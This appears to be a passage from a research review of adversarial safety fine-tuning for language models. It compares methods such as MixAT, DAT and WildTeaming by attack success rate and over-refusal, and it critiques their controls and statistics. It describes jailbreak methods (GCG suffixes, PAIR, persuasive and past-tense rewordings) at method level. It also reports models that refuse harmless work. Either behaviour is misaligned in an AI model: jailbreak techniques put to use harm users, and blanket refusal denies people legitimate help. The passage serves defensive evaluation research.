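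| Rival explanation | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning would have lowered ASR | Train an arm on as many harmless prompts, with the same settings (a compute-matched control) |
| The model saw more safety data | Replace the adversarial prompts with as many plain harmful requests |
| The target answers were better | Give every arm the same answers |
| The model refuses whatever looks suspicious | Test it on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks |
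| The model no longer writes sensible answers | Read its answers and test its ordinary abilities |
| Chance | Repeat the training with several random seeds and report margins of error |

The comparisons in earlier sections include only some of these controls. MixAT's component comparison separates the effect of rewordings from that of perturbations, and the test of the best 16 prompts against the worst 16 keeps the amount of data fixed. Neither includes a model trained only on harmless prompts.

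### What harmless fine-tuning does by itself

Fine-tuning on harmless data can move ASR in either direction. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and tested each model on 440 plain harmful requests. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the model complied with substantially more requests after training. Training Llama-3.2-1B on the same questions with answers it had written itself did much less damage. With Dolly's questions, the model was safer after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe by the end of training than it was at the start. Most of the harm therefore came from unfamiliar answers rather than from fitting an adapter.

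*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 80 combinations of model, harmless dataset and adapter settings. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average than at the start, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe, and Qwen3-4B, which had begun with a high rate of harmful answers, was safer. A developer who trained Qwen3-4B on adversarial prompts for that long would probably see ASR fall even if the prompts had no effect. Because the results vary so much between models, each project has to run its own control on harmless data.

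The control data shouldn't be too narrow. When Vishnubhotla's team trained models on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, some of the models also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies as harmful. A judge that checks whether the reply carries out the request would probably label them as failed attacks, making the damaged model look robust.

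### Wording, quantity and answers

*WildTeaming at Scale* provides the best test of whether the adversarial wording matters. It trained several copies of Llama 2 7B on the same 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data added | ASR, WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts | ASR, jailbreaks written by people | ASR, plain HarmBench requests | Refusals, harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
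|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 58.2% | 49.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial harmful | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |

The second and fourth arms had ASRs of 57.5% and 2.5% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, probably because their training prompts were worded differently. Both arms seem to have had the same amount of safety data, since the team sampled 50,000 examples of each kind. The refusals can't explain much of the gap either, because WildJailbreak pairs each adversarial prompt with the refusal written for the plain request behind it.

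More surprisingly, the third arm, trained on adversarial harmful prompts alone, did no better than plain data on jailbreaks written by people. ASR fell to 16.0% only in the fourth arm, which also included harmless prompts in the same style. Without those, the model can learn to refuse the style of WildTeaming's rewrites, which jailbreaks written by people don't share. The third arm also had half as much safety data as the fourth, but quantity probably isn't the main reason, since adding harmless prompts to the plain data lowered the same ASR by only 5.6 points. Each figure comes from one training run.

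The answers used in training also need to be controlled. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, training the smaller Gemma 3 model on Gemma 2's refusals made it much harder to jailbreak than training it on its own answers did. Researchers who introduce new prompts and new refusals together could easily credit the prompts with a gain that came from the refusals.

### Blanket refusal

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show how good ASR can look when a model refuses nearly everything. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that other developers had fine-tuned to remove refusals, and trained them on plain harmful requests paired with refusals. One arm also trained on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The other used only 248 harmless requests, which GPT-4o had made by taking the harmful intent out of the training requests and keeping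 everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. The results for Llama were:

| Measure | Starting model | With Alpaca | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Refusals, ordinary conversation | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
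| Refusals, harmless OR-Bench requests | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The Alpaca arm has the lower attack success rate (ASR), but it is useless because it refuses nearly every school mathematics problem. The large retain set didn't prevent this.

The two retain sets differ in size as well as content, so Xue's team also had GPT-4o rewrite the matched requests with progressively fewer of the original details. With the first set of looser rewrites, refusals of ordinary conversation rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and with the loosest they reached 60.3%, about the same as with Alpaca. The difference therefore came from how closely the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones. ASR on SORRY-Bench was also lower with both sets of looser rewrites, at 3.5% and 4.2%, so part of the apparent gain in safety was extra caution. All these figures come from matching refusal phrases, a crude measure, but its errors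 are unlikely to account for differences this large.

WildTeaming's arm with only adversarial harmful prompts shows the same thing for jailbreaks, because it over-refused despite its 300,000 general examples.

### Training on the prompts that fail most often

Gupta and colleagues combined several of these controls in one experiment on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first measured how often each adversarial prompt worked on the model they were about to train:

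1. They took 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each.
2. Three judges (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labelled every answer, and the majority decided.
3. The share of a prompt's 64 answers that were harmful became its harmful rate, the measure of its difficulty.
4. They kept the prompts that had failed sometimes but not always.
5. For each of these, they picked one of the model's safe answers at random as the training target.

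The pool included only prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, because the model needs a harmful answer to correct and a safe one to imitate. For the 8B model, this excluded 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful answer and 5 that always did, leaving 2,388. The 3B model's pool had 2,488.

This selection took 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgements for each model. Gupta and colleagues present it as an alternative to a curated set of adversarial prompts, but the candidates came from WildJailbreak, so the method still depends on someone else's generator. It also produces a pool of mostly easy prompts. In the easier half of the 8B pool, 39% of the prompts drew exactly one harmful answer in 64 attempts. Some of these may be judging errors. If the majority vote wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a prompt that drew only safe answers would still have a 47% chance of at least one flag.

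They then trained five arms for each model and reported results halfway through each arm's data:

| Arm | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest half | half of the pool with the highest harmful rates | none |
| Random half | random half of the pool | none |
| Harmless control | none | plain, with the model's own answers |
| Hardest half, mixed | same as the hardest half | as many jailbreak-like ones |
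| Random half, mixed | same as the random half | the same jailbreak-like ones |

To get helpful answers to the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, they sampled four answers to each prompt and used one that wasn't a refusal. With the 8B model, all four answers were refusals for about 9% of the prompts, so they dropped those prompts.

Each prompt has the same safe answer in every arm that uses it. If each arm had drawn its own answers, one might have received firmer refusals by chance, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of the prompts with the effect of the answers. The order of the examples is fixed for a similar reason. The training program reads them from top to bottom, and the mixed arms alternate harmful and harmless prompts. After 200 examples, a mixed arm has therefore trained on the same 100 harmful prompts, in the same order, as the matching harmful-only arm has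 after 100 examples. The harmful-only arm shows the effect of the harmful prompts alone, and any difference in the mixed arm comes from adding the harmless ones.

However, the order of the prompts weakens the comparison between the hardest and random halves. Gupta and colleagues sorted the hardest half from hardest to easiest but shuffled the random half. Because the learning rate declines during training, the hardest prompts in the sorted arm also got some of the largest updates. The paper attributes any difference between the arms to which prompts each saw, but the order could also contribute. Another arm with the hardest half in random order would separate the two effects. The halves also overlap, since a random half of the pool contains about half of the hardest prompts, which should make any effect of difficulty look smaller than it is.

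### What the five arms show

Each cell below gives the figure for the 8B model first, then the 3B model. The mixed arms use twice as many training examples, so the harmless control appears twice, once for each length of training.

| Arm | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | ASR, ClearHarm | Refusals, harmless jailbreak-like prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
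| Starting model | 11.5% / 20.1% | 3.2% / 6.5% | 1.1% / 8.0% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Harmless control, shorter | 12.8% / 11.8% | 4.7% / 6.2% | 6.8% / 10.6% | 32.4% / 17.6% | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% / 1.1% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% / 0.9% | 0.9% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Harmless control, longer | 13.6% / 15.7% | 5.0% / 8.2% | 8.1% / 16.6% | 30.5% / 15.2% | 5.5% / 3.9% |
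| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% / 3.4% | 2.9% / 1.8% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% / 6.8% | 4.4% / 3.8% | 0.0% / 1.7% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

On the 8B model, harmless fine-tuning explains none of the gain. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1% after training on the hardest half, but rose to 12.8% after harmless fine-tuning.

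On the 3B model, the harmless control alone cut ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, which is 8.3 of the 19 points by which ASR fell with the hardest half. Gupta and colleagues don't mention this because they discuss the control only as a possible cause of over-refusal. Compared with the control instead of the starting model, the hardest half lowered ASR by 10.7 points on both models, so the 3B model no longer appears to benefit more.

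It isn't clear why the 3B control improved. The control trains the model on its own answers, which also made Llama-3.2-1B briefly safer in one of Fraser's experiments. But some of the 8.3-point improvement may be due to chance, because the same control model became less safe on ClearHarm, and its ASR on WildJailbreak went back up to 15.7% with longer training.

None of the five arms was trained on plain harmful requests, so the experiment shows that training on jailbreaks paired with safe answers lowers ASR, but not that the jailbreak wording was necessary. WildTeaming's arms suggest that it was, but they started from a model with no safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B on plain requests alone helped against GCG but not PAIR.

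The evidence on over-refusal is much clearer. The hardest half raised refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts from 22.4% to 83.8% on the 8B model and from 14.3% to 90.0% on the 3B model, while the control reached only 32.4% and 17.6%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the adversarial data caused the over-refusal, and the large gap on both models supports this. Because the models trained on the hardest half refuse most prompts in that style, their very low ASRs are weak evidence of whether they can recognise harm.

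### What mixing in harmless prompts achieved

Adding harmless jailbreak-like prompts to the hardest half lowered the refusal rate on such prompts from 83.8% to 49.0% for the 8B model and from 90.0% to 66.2% for the 3B model. Attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak rose by 3.0 points for the 8B model and 2.3 points for the 3B model. Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff, but the models trained on the mixture still refuse far more harmless prompts than the starting models did.

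On WildGuardMix, neither mixed arm of the 8B model ended well below the starting model's ASR of 3.2%, although Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed arms that way on all three safety tests. The hardest mixed arm had an ASR of 2.9%, and the random mixed arm rose to 4.4%. The random mixed arm also refused 39.8% of WildGuardMix's harmless jailbreak-like prompts, up from 20.2% before training. Its rise in ASR could easily be chance, because the percentages fit a test of about 340 prompts, and the difference would then be four prompts.

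Each mixed arm has a lower refusal rate than its counterpart without harmless prompts, but a higher ASR on WildJailbreak. Neither is better on both measures, which contradicts the paper's claim that the mixed arms' trade-offs are strictly better. Which one to prefer depends on how much a harmful answer matters compared with a mistaken refusal.

The compute match between the mixed arms and the longer control is looser than it appears. Both trained on about 2,400 examples, but by then the control had finished its data and the mixed arms were only halfway through theirs. If each run's learning rate declined over the length of its own data, as is usual, the mixed arms had a total learning rate, summed over all updates, about 64% higher than the control's. A control with twice as much data, stopped halfway, would fix this.

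Over-refusal also remained much higher than in WildTeaming. This could be because Gupta and colleagues started with models that were already cautious, or because they used about 1,200 harmless jailbreak-like prompts, whereas WildTeaming seems to have used about 50,000.

### Whether harder prompts are better

In the arms without harmless prompts, training on the hardest half did slightly better than training on the random half on the 8B model and slightly worse on the 3B model. Both 3B arms had an ASR close to zero, which left little room for a difference. In the mixed arms, training on the hardest half gave a lower ASR on WildJailbreak for both models, by 2.8 and 3.4 points, but the models also refused more harmless jailbreak-like prompts, by 19.0 and 13.8 points. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the hardest prompts shifts the balance towards safety instead of improving both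 safety and helpfulness.

About two-thirds of the reduction in ASR from harder prompts could come from simply refusing more often. Suppose a system based on the 8B model sent a random 39% of its prompts to the random-half model and the rest to the random mixed model. It would refuse 49.0% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, the same share as the hardest mixed model, and its ASR would be 6.0%. The hardest mixed model's ASR was 5.1%, so its advantage shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.9. The same calculation on the 3B model shrinks the advantage from 3.4 points to 1.3. Hu and colleagues found a larger effect of prompt choice at equal compliance with harmless requests, but their contrast was much more extreme.

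### How much could be chance

A small test gives a very uncertain ASR. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, recommend reporting a confidence interval. If $s$ of $n$ prompts succeed, the 95% interval runs from

$$B(0.025;\,s,\,n-s+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,s+1,\,n-s)$$

where $B$ gives the value below which a beta distribution has the stated share of its probability. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. For 6 successes in 40, MixAT's result on Zephyr-7B, it runs from about 6% to 30%.

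Comparing two models on the same prompts can be more precise, because only the prompts on which they differ matter. Suppose attacks succeed on 30 of 200 prompts with model A and 20 with model B, and 18 of these are the same prompts. Then 12 prompts succeed only on A and 2 only on B. The standard test divides the difference by the square root of the sum:

$$z=\frac{12-2}{\sqrt{12+2}}\approx 2.7$$

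A value above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of prompts would give only about 1.5.

These calculations account for the choice of test prompts but not for randomness in training. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. Gupta and colleagues report one seed. WildJailbreak's test has 2,000 harmful prompts, enough to make the gaps of 2.8 and 3.4 points between the hardest and random mixed arms statistically clear for those particular models, but another seed could shrink or reverse them. It is somewhat reassuring that the gaps are in the same direction on both models and that rates near zero should vary less than rates near 80%. The over-refusal caused by training on harmful prompts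 alone is far too large to be due to the seed.

Models also choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped between seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Gupta and colleagues tested one answer per prompt, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, which can miss harmful answers that the model gives only some of the time. Before training, the 8B model had an ASR of 11.5% on the test prompts, but 48% of the 5,000 prompts sampled in the selection step drew at least one harmful answer in 64 attempts. Sampling 64 answers per prompt again after training would show whether the prompts had stopped working or only worked less often.

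The arms also have to use identical test settings. When Beyer's team ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, it fell to 47%.

### A design for a sound experiment

An experiment to show what adversarial prompts contribute could start with about 1,200 harmful requests. For each one, a generator writes several rewordings, and the starting model answers each rewording 64 times. The researchers keep one rewording that often succeeds and one that never does. They also choose one safe answer that fits the request however it is worded. They then train five arms with the same adapter settings, number of updates and learning-rate schedule:

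| Arm | First half of the data | Second half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | plain harmless prompts | harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
| B | plain harmful requests | the same as A |
| C | rewordings that never succeed | the same as A |
| D | rewordings that often succeed | the same as A |
| E | the same as D | plain harmless prompts |

Comparing B with A measures the effect of ordinary refusal training. Comparing D with B measures the added effect of the adversarial wording, and comparing D with C shows whether the prompts must succeed in jailbreaking the model or only look like jailbreaks. Comparing D with E shows whether the harmless prompts need to resemble jailbreaks. B, C and D use the same requests and safe answers, and each training run should put them in the same random order.

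Fraser's most extreme result, a range of nine points across five runs, gives a rough estimate of how many seeds are needed. It suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With five seeds per arm, the experiment could then detect a difference of about six points, while detecting a gap of 2.8 points would take about 16 seeds per arm. The seed should change both the data order and the adapter's starting values, and all arms should use the same seeds. Even 80 runs would be feasible on models of this size, at around 240 updates each.

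Before comparing ASRs, the researchers should scale each finished adapter until every arm refuses the same share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts on a validation set. They should fix this target, the stopping point and the main comparisons in advance. Gupta and colleagues chose their halfway point after looking at how difficult the prompts were, and they list this as a limitation. The final test should use separate prompts and at least two judges, because Vishnubhotla's team found that conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the judge. If the researchers can repeat only one comparison on a second model family, they should compare D with B, because that comparison isolates the adversarial wording.

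## Testing on attacks left out of training

A model that refuses the adversarial prompts in its training data may have learned to recognise harm, or only to recognise patterns specific to the generator that produced them. Researchers try to distinguish the two by testing the model on attacks left out of training. But these attacks may differ only slightly from the training prompts, for example in wording, or they may come from an attacker who has studied the defence.

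### Four kinds of unseen test

| Test | What is new | What a low attack success rate (ASR) shows |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same generator | the wording | the model didn't just memorise its training prompts |
| New harmful requests | the request behind the prompt | its refusals extend beyond the requests in the training set |
| New attack method | the way of disguising the request | its refusals don't depend on one generator's habits |
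| Adaptive attack | prompts designed or optimised against this model | this attacker, with this much effort, rarely got through |

A test can be of several kinds at once, and whether an attack is new depends on what the model was trained on. A GCG attack on R2D2 is adaptive because GCG, the token-by-token search, optimises its suffixes against R2D2's finished weights. But the method isn't new, because R2D2 was trained on GCG prompts. For a model trained only on paraphrases, GCG would be both adaptive and new.

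A failed attack shows only that one method, with a certain amount of computation, didn't find a weakness. With Rainbow Teaming, for example, the attack success rate after training was 0.3% on the saved test prompts but 39% in a new search.

### Results attack by attack

Training on one kind of attack can leave a model highly vulnerable to another. *MIXAT* reports the following attack success rates (ASRs) for versions of Zephyr-7B on the same 40 HarmBench requests. PAP rewords a request persuasively, and the last column gives results for jailbreaks written by people.

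| Training | Plain requests | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| GCG prompts (R2D2) | 7.5% | 65.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Rewordings alone | 17.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Perturbations alone (released CAT) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
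| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |

R2D2 resisted GCG but not persuasive rewording, and the model trained on rewordings had the opposite weakness. For each model, at least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 77.5% of requests, but testing each model only on the attack used in its training would have made both look safe.

Protection carried over to some other attacks, but it is hard to predict which. The model trained on rewordings also resisted TAP and PAIR fairly well, which makes sense because both disguise requests in fluent text. It also resisted AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts from human-written jailbreaks, but the human-written jailbreaks still succeeded against it 57.5% of the time.

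The choice of unseen attack can also affect which defence looks better. The MixAT team tried two more attacks on Llama-3-8B. BEAST, which adds a suffix as GCG does, succeeded on none of the requests with either CAT or MixAT. I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, succeeded on 0% of requests with CAT and 8% with MixAT. On these two attacks alone, CAT would seem at least as robust as MixAT. But in the main test, at least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 82.5% of requests with CAT and 25% with MixAT.

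Reusing old adversarial prompts makes a model look safer than generating new ones against it. In another *MIXAT* test, GCG suffixes optimised against the version of Zephyr-7B trained on reworded requests succeeded on 47.5% of requests, while suffixes copied from three other versions succeeded on only 12.5% to 30%. GCG was MixAT's main weakness and succeeded on 12.5% of requests when run directly against it, but suffixes copied from the undefended model and from CAT never worked.

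### New harmful requests

All the tests of Zephyr-7B above use requests from HarmBench. To see whether the results depended on those requests, the MixAT team repeated four of the attacks (asking directly, PAP, TAP and PAIR) with 40 harmful questions from XSTest.

| Training | PAIR, HarmBench | PAIR, XSTest | At least one of four, HarmBench | At least one of four, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
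| GCG prompts (R2D2) | 7.5% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Perturbations alone (released CAT) | 42.5% | 0% | 70.0% | 35.0% |
| Rewordings alone | 32.5% | 2.5% | 67.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*MIXAT* describes the trends on the two sets as similar, but R2D2 is a clear exception. PAIR succeeded against it on 3 of 40 HarmBench requests and 35 of 40 XSTest questions. The three models trained on only one kind of attack also looked about equally weak on HarmBench, while their at-least-one ASRs on XSTest ranged from 15% to 95%.

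R2D2's low ASR under PAIR is therefore weak evidence of how it handles other requests. HarmBench mostly phrases its behaviours as commands, whereas XSTest uses questions. Xhonneux and colleagues had already concluded that R2D2 overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests, and a model that recognised commands of this kind would be much less prepared for questions. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, though it would be easy to do so by rewriting the same commands as questions.

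Test requests are new to a model only if its training data contains nothing similar. MixAT uses the same harmful requests for training as CAT. *MIXAT* describes these requests as similar to those in HarmBench, the source of its main test, and reports no check for overlap. Beyer and colleagues warn that when test data resembles the training data, an adversarially trained model looks more robust than it is. They recommend fixed, separate sets of requests for training and testing.

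The XSTest results are somewhat reassuring because MixAT also resisted all four attacks on questions from a different source. However, the test did not include GCG, the attack that worked best against MixAT, and zero successes on 40 questions is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 9%.

Removing exact duplicates could still leave test requests that are reworded versions of training requests. A better check would find the training request closest in meaning to each test request, then report attack success rate (ASR) separately for test requests with and without a close match. If ASR were much higher for those without, the overall ASR would understate how often attacks succeed on new requests.

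### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested an attack that requires no optimisation. They had a language model rewrite each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version drew a harmful answer.

With GPT-4 as judge, ASR rose from 0% for plain requests to 27% for Llama-3-8B, and from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o. For R2D2, the only model in the study adversarially trained against GCG, it rose from 23% to 98%. These models are all old now, but R2D2's result is still informative because training on the worst suffixes an intensive search could find did almost nothing to prepare it for an ordinary change of grammar. In Hu and colleagues' terms, this is a coverage error rather than a search error.

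Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, all paired with the same refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with the same 394 examples.

| Share of refusals in the data | Ordinary conversations, approximately | ASR, past-tense questions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
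| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

(The figures without fine-tuning appear to cover all 100 harmful requests.)

A few hundred examples were enough to close this gap, but the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The mixture with 2% refusals may be the most useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that it had a lower ASR than Llama-3-8B (24% vs. 27%) and a lower over-refusal rate (6% vs. 19%). They expect more data to improve the balance between the two further.

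The experiment shows that the model can learn to refuse past-tense versions of new requests, but not that it would refuse other simple rewordings. The same generator wrote the training and test questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that questions about the future also worked on the original models, though less often. They didn't try those questions on the fine-tuned models, which would have been a simple test of whether training on past-tense requests also led the models to refuse other rewordings.

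The over-refusal test has a similar gap, because its 100 harmless requests match the topics of the harmful ones but aren't phrased in the past tense. A model that had learned to refuse sensitive questions about history could therefore still score well.

### A test that favours one defence

Hu and colleagues compared DAT, their method that combines diffusion prompts with perturbations, with earlier defences on 100 JailbreakBench requests and five attacks. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

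| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variation | Plain, 1,000 samples | Diffusion prompts | At least one | XSTest harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
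| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit breakers are a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Hu and colleagues note that the training data for circuit breakers included XSTest, so this defence's XSTest score is not comparable with the others.

DAT's at-least-one ASR is 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT with GCG, the next best method. But nearly all of this difference comes from the attack with diffusion prompts. DAT's training prompts came from the same kind of diffusion sampling, though for different requests, so this attack method was left out of training for every model in the table except DAT.

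MixAT had a lower ASR than DAT on both GCG (4% compared with 8%) and PAIR (3% compared with 8%). The GCG comparison slightly favours MixAT, because this version trained on some GCG prompts. PAIR is a fairer comparison, although MixAT's paraphrases are closer in style to PAIR's prompts than GCG's suffixes are. The differences, four requests on GCG and five on PAIR, are small enough to be due to chance.

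Without the diffusion attack, MixAT would probably do slightly better than DAT on Llama-3-8B. We estimate that at least one of the other four attacks succeeded on 4% to 10% of requests with MixAT and 8% to 18% with DAT, depending on how much their successes overlapped. On Qwen2.5-14B, the at-least-one ASR across all five attacks was 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. Without the diffusion attack, we estimate 5% to 7% for MixAT and 5% to 8% for DAT, so the two would be about level.

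The diffusion result still shows that MixAT has a serious weakness and that DAT greatly reduces it, with about the same over-refusal on Llama-3-8B and less on Qwen2.5-14B. In the MixAT paper, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 15% of requests with this Llama-3-8B model. One attack that MixAT's developers hadn't considered raised the figure to 77%, though the requests and the judge also changed. The comparison can't show whether DAT would do better than MixAT against the next new attack.

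The number of attempts also affects how strong an attack looks. The diffusion attack apparently used 1,024 prompts per request, while PAIR made 20 attempts. If each prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64% with 1,024 prompts and 2% with 20. The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because random variation and repeated sampling of the plain request each used 1,000 attempts and almost never worked on MixAT.

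Hu and colleagues begin their argument with past-tense and translated requests but report no test of either. Both would be good tests of attacks left out of training, because neither DAT nor MixAT was designed to train on them. The comparison of DAT with MixAT also uses a released MixAT model that was trained on different requests with different settings, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the diffusion prompts. The comparison of DAT with CAT isolates that effect better, because Hu's team trained both models with the same number of updates.

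Overlap between training and test requests could help DAT too. Hu's team trained on HarmBench requests, and 27 of their 100 test requests came from HarmBench or an earlier competition. They report no overlap check either. If all 27 had been in the training set and DAT had resisted every one, the 36 successes would fall among the other 73 requests, for an ASR of 49%. That is still well below 77%, so copied requests can't explain the whole gap. Any of the other 73 that resemble training requests could still make DAT look better than it is, but MixAT's training requests also resembled HarmBench's, so overlap may have helped both models.

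### Adaptive attacks

GCG and PAIR adjust their prompts to the target model's weights or answers, but the MixAT and DAT teams largely used the standard versions of these attacks. Neither team changed an attack to exploit how its own defence works, as a determined attacker would. *MIXAT* acknowledges that adversarial training remains vulnerable to attackers who invent strategies outside the training data.

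Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority. A near-zero success rate against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

An adaptive test is hard to standardise because an attack that works against one defence may not work against another. Adaptive tests are therefore better for showing whether a defence fails than for ranking defences. Researchers who want to do both could run the same standard attacks on every model, then use a fixed amount of computation and expert time to try to break each one.

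### How much the results vary

Attacks choose many of their words or tokens at random, so repeating an attack can change the result by far more than the 2.5 percentage points that one of the 40 requests contributes. For example, the released CAT model's at-least-one ASR ranged from 40% to 70% over three rounds. An attacker who made all three attempts would succeed on at least 70% of the requests.

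PAIR accounts for much of this variation, with ASRs from 5% to 42.5%. If each request succeeded or failed independently of the others, the standard deviation between runs would be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.217\,(1-0.217)}{40}}\approx 0.065$$

where 0.217 is the average ASR. That is 6.5 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation was 19.1. Something probably differed between whole runs, such as the judge or the attacking model's settings. Adding more requests wouldn't remove this kind of variation, so researchers need to repeat the whole attack.

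Testing on more requests helps find rare failures. In tests that left out GCG, no attack on MixAT succeeded for any of the 40 requests, but attacks succeeded for 16 requests when the set was expanded to 240. *MIXAT* concludes that the 40 requests are a good proxy for the larger set. That seems right for the ranking of MixAT and CAT, but less so for individual results. For example, PAIR's ASR against CAT was 42.5% on the small set and 20.8% on the large one.

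Training also adds randomness. Three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed all had an at-least-one ASR of 12.5%, but they answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. This range is nearly as wide as the gap between MixAT and DualAT in the main results. A single training run can therefore be misleading about over-refusal even when the ASR is stable.

The randomness of a model's answers also affects test results. MixAT sampled ten answers to each GCG prompt from its Llama-3-8B model at several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the average ASR barely changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful increased.

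An attack can also fail because of a mistake in its code. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 2 by 28%. Such an error makes the defence look stronger than it is and isn't obvious from the output. They also found that widely used versions of GCG allow some tokens that a user couldn't enter, which can make a defence look weaker than it is. Running each attack on a model with a known vulnerability would help to catch both problems.

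### Judges and benchmarks

The choice of judge can change which of two models looks safer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored their past-tense attack with three judges:

| Model | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 56% | 79% |

R2D2 looks less safe than GPT-4o when judged by GPT-4 or phrase matching, but safer when judged by Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-8B was by far the safest under all three judges, so the choice of judge matters most when models are similarly safe.

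False alarms also accumulate over an attack's many attempts, as they can over the 64 answers that Gupta and colleagues sampled per prompt. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a request that never drew a harmful answer would still count as a successful attack 18% of the time after 20 attempts. With an error rate of 0.01%, this would happen about 10% of the time after 1,024 attempts. Clear refusals are easy to judge, which is probably why CAT and DAT could score 0% after 1,000 random variations per request. Vague or off-topic answers are more likely to cause false alarms, so researchers should check a sample of the apparent successes by hand.

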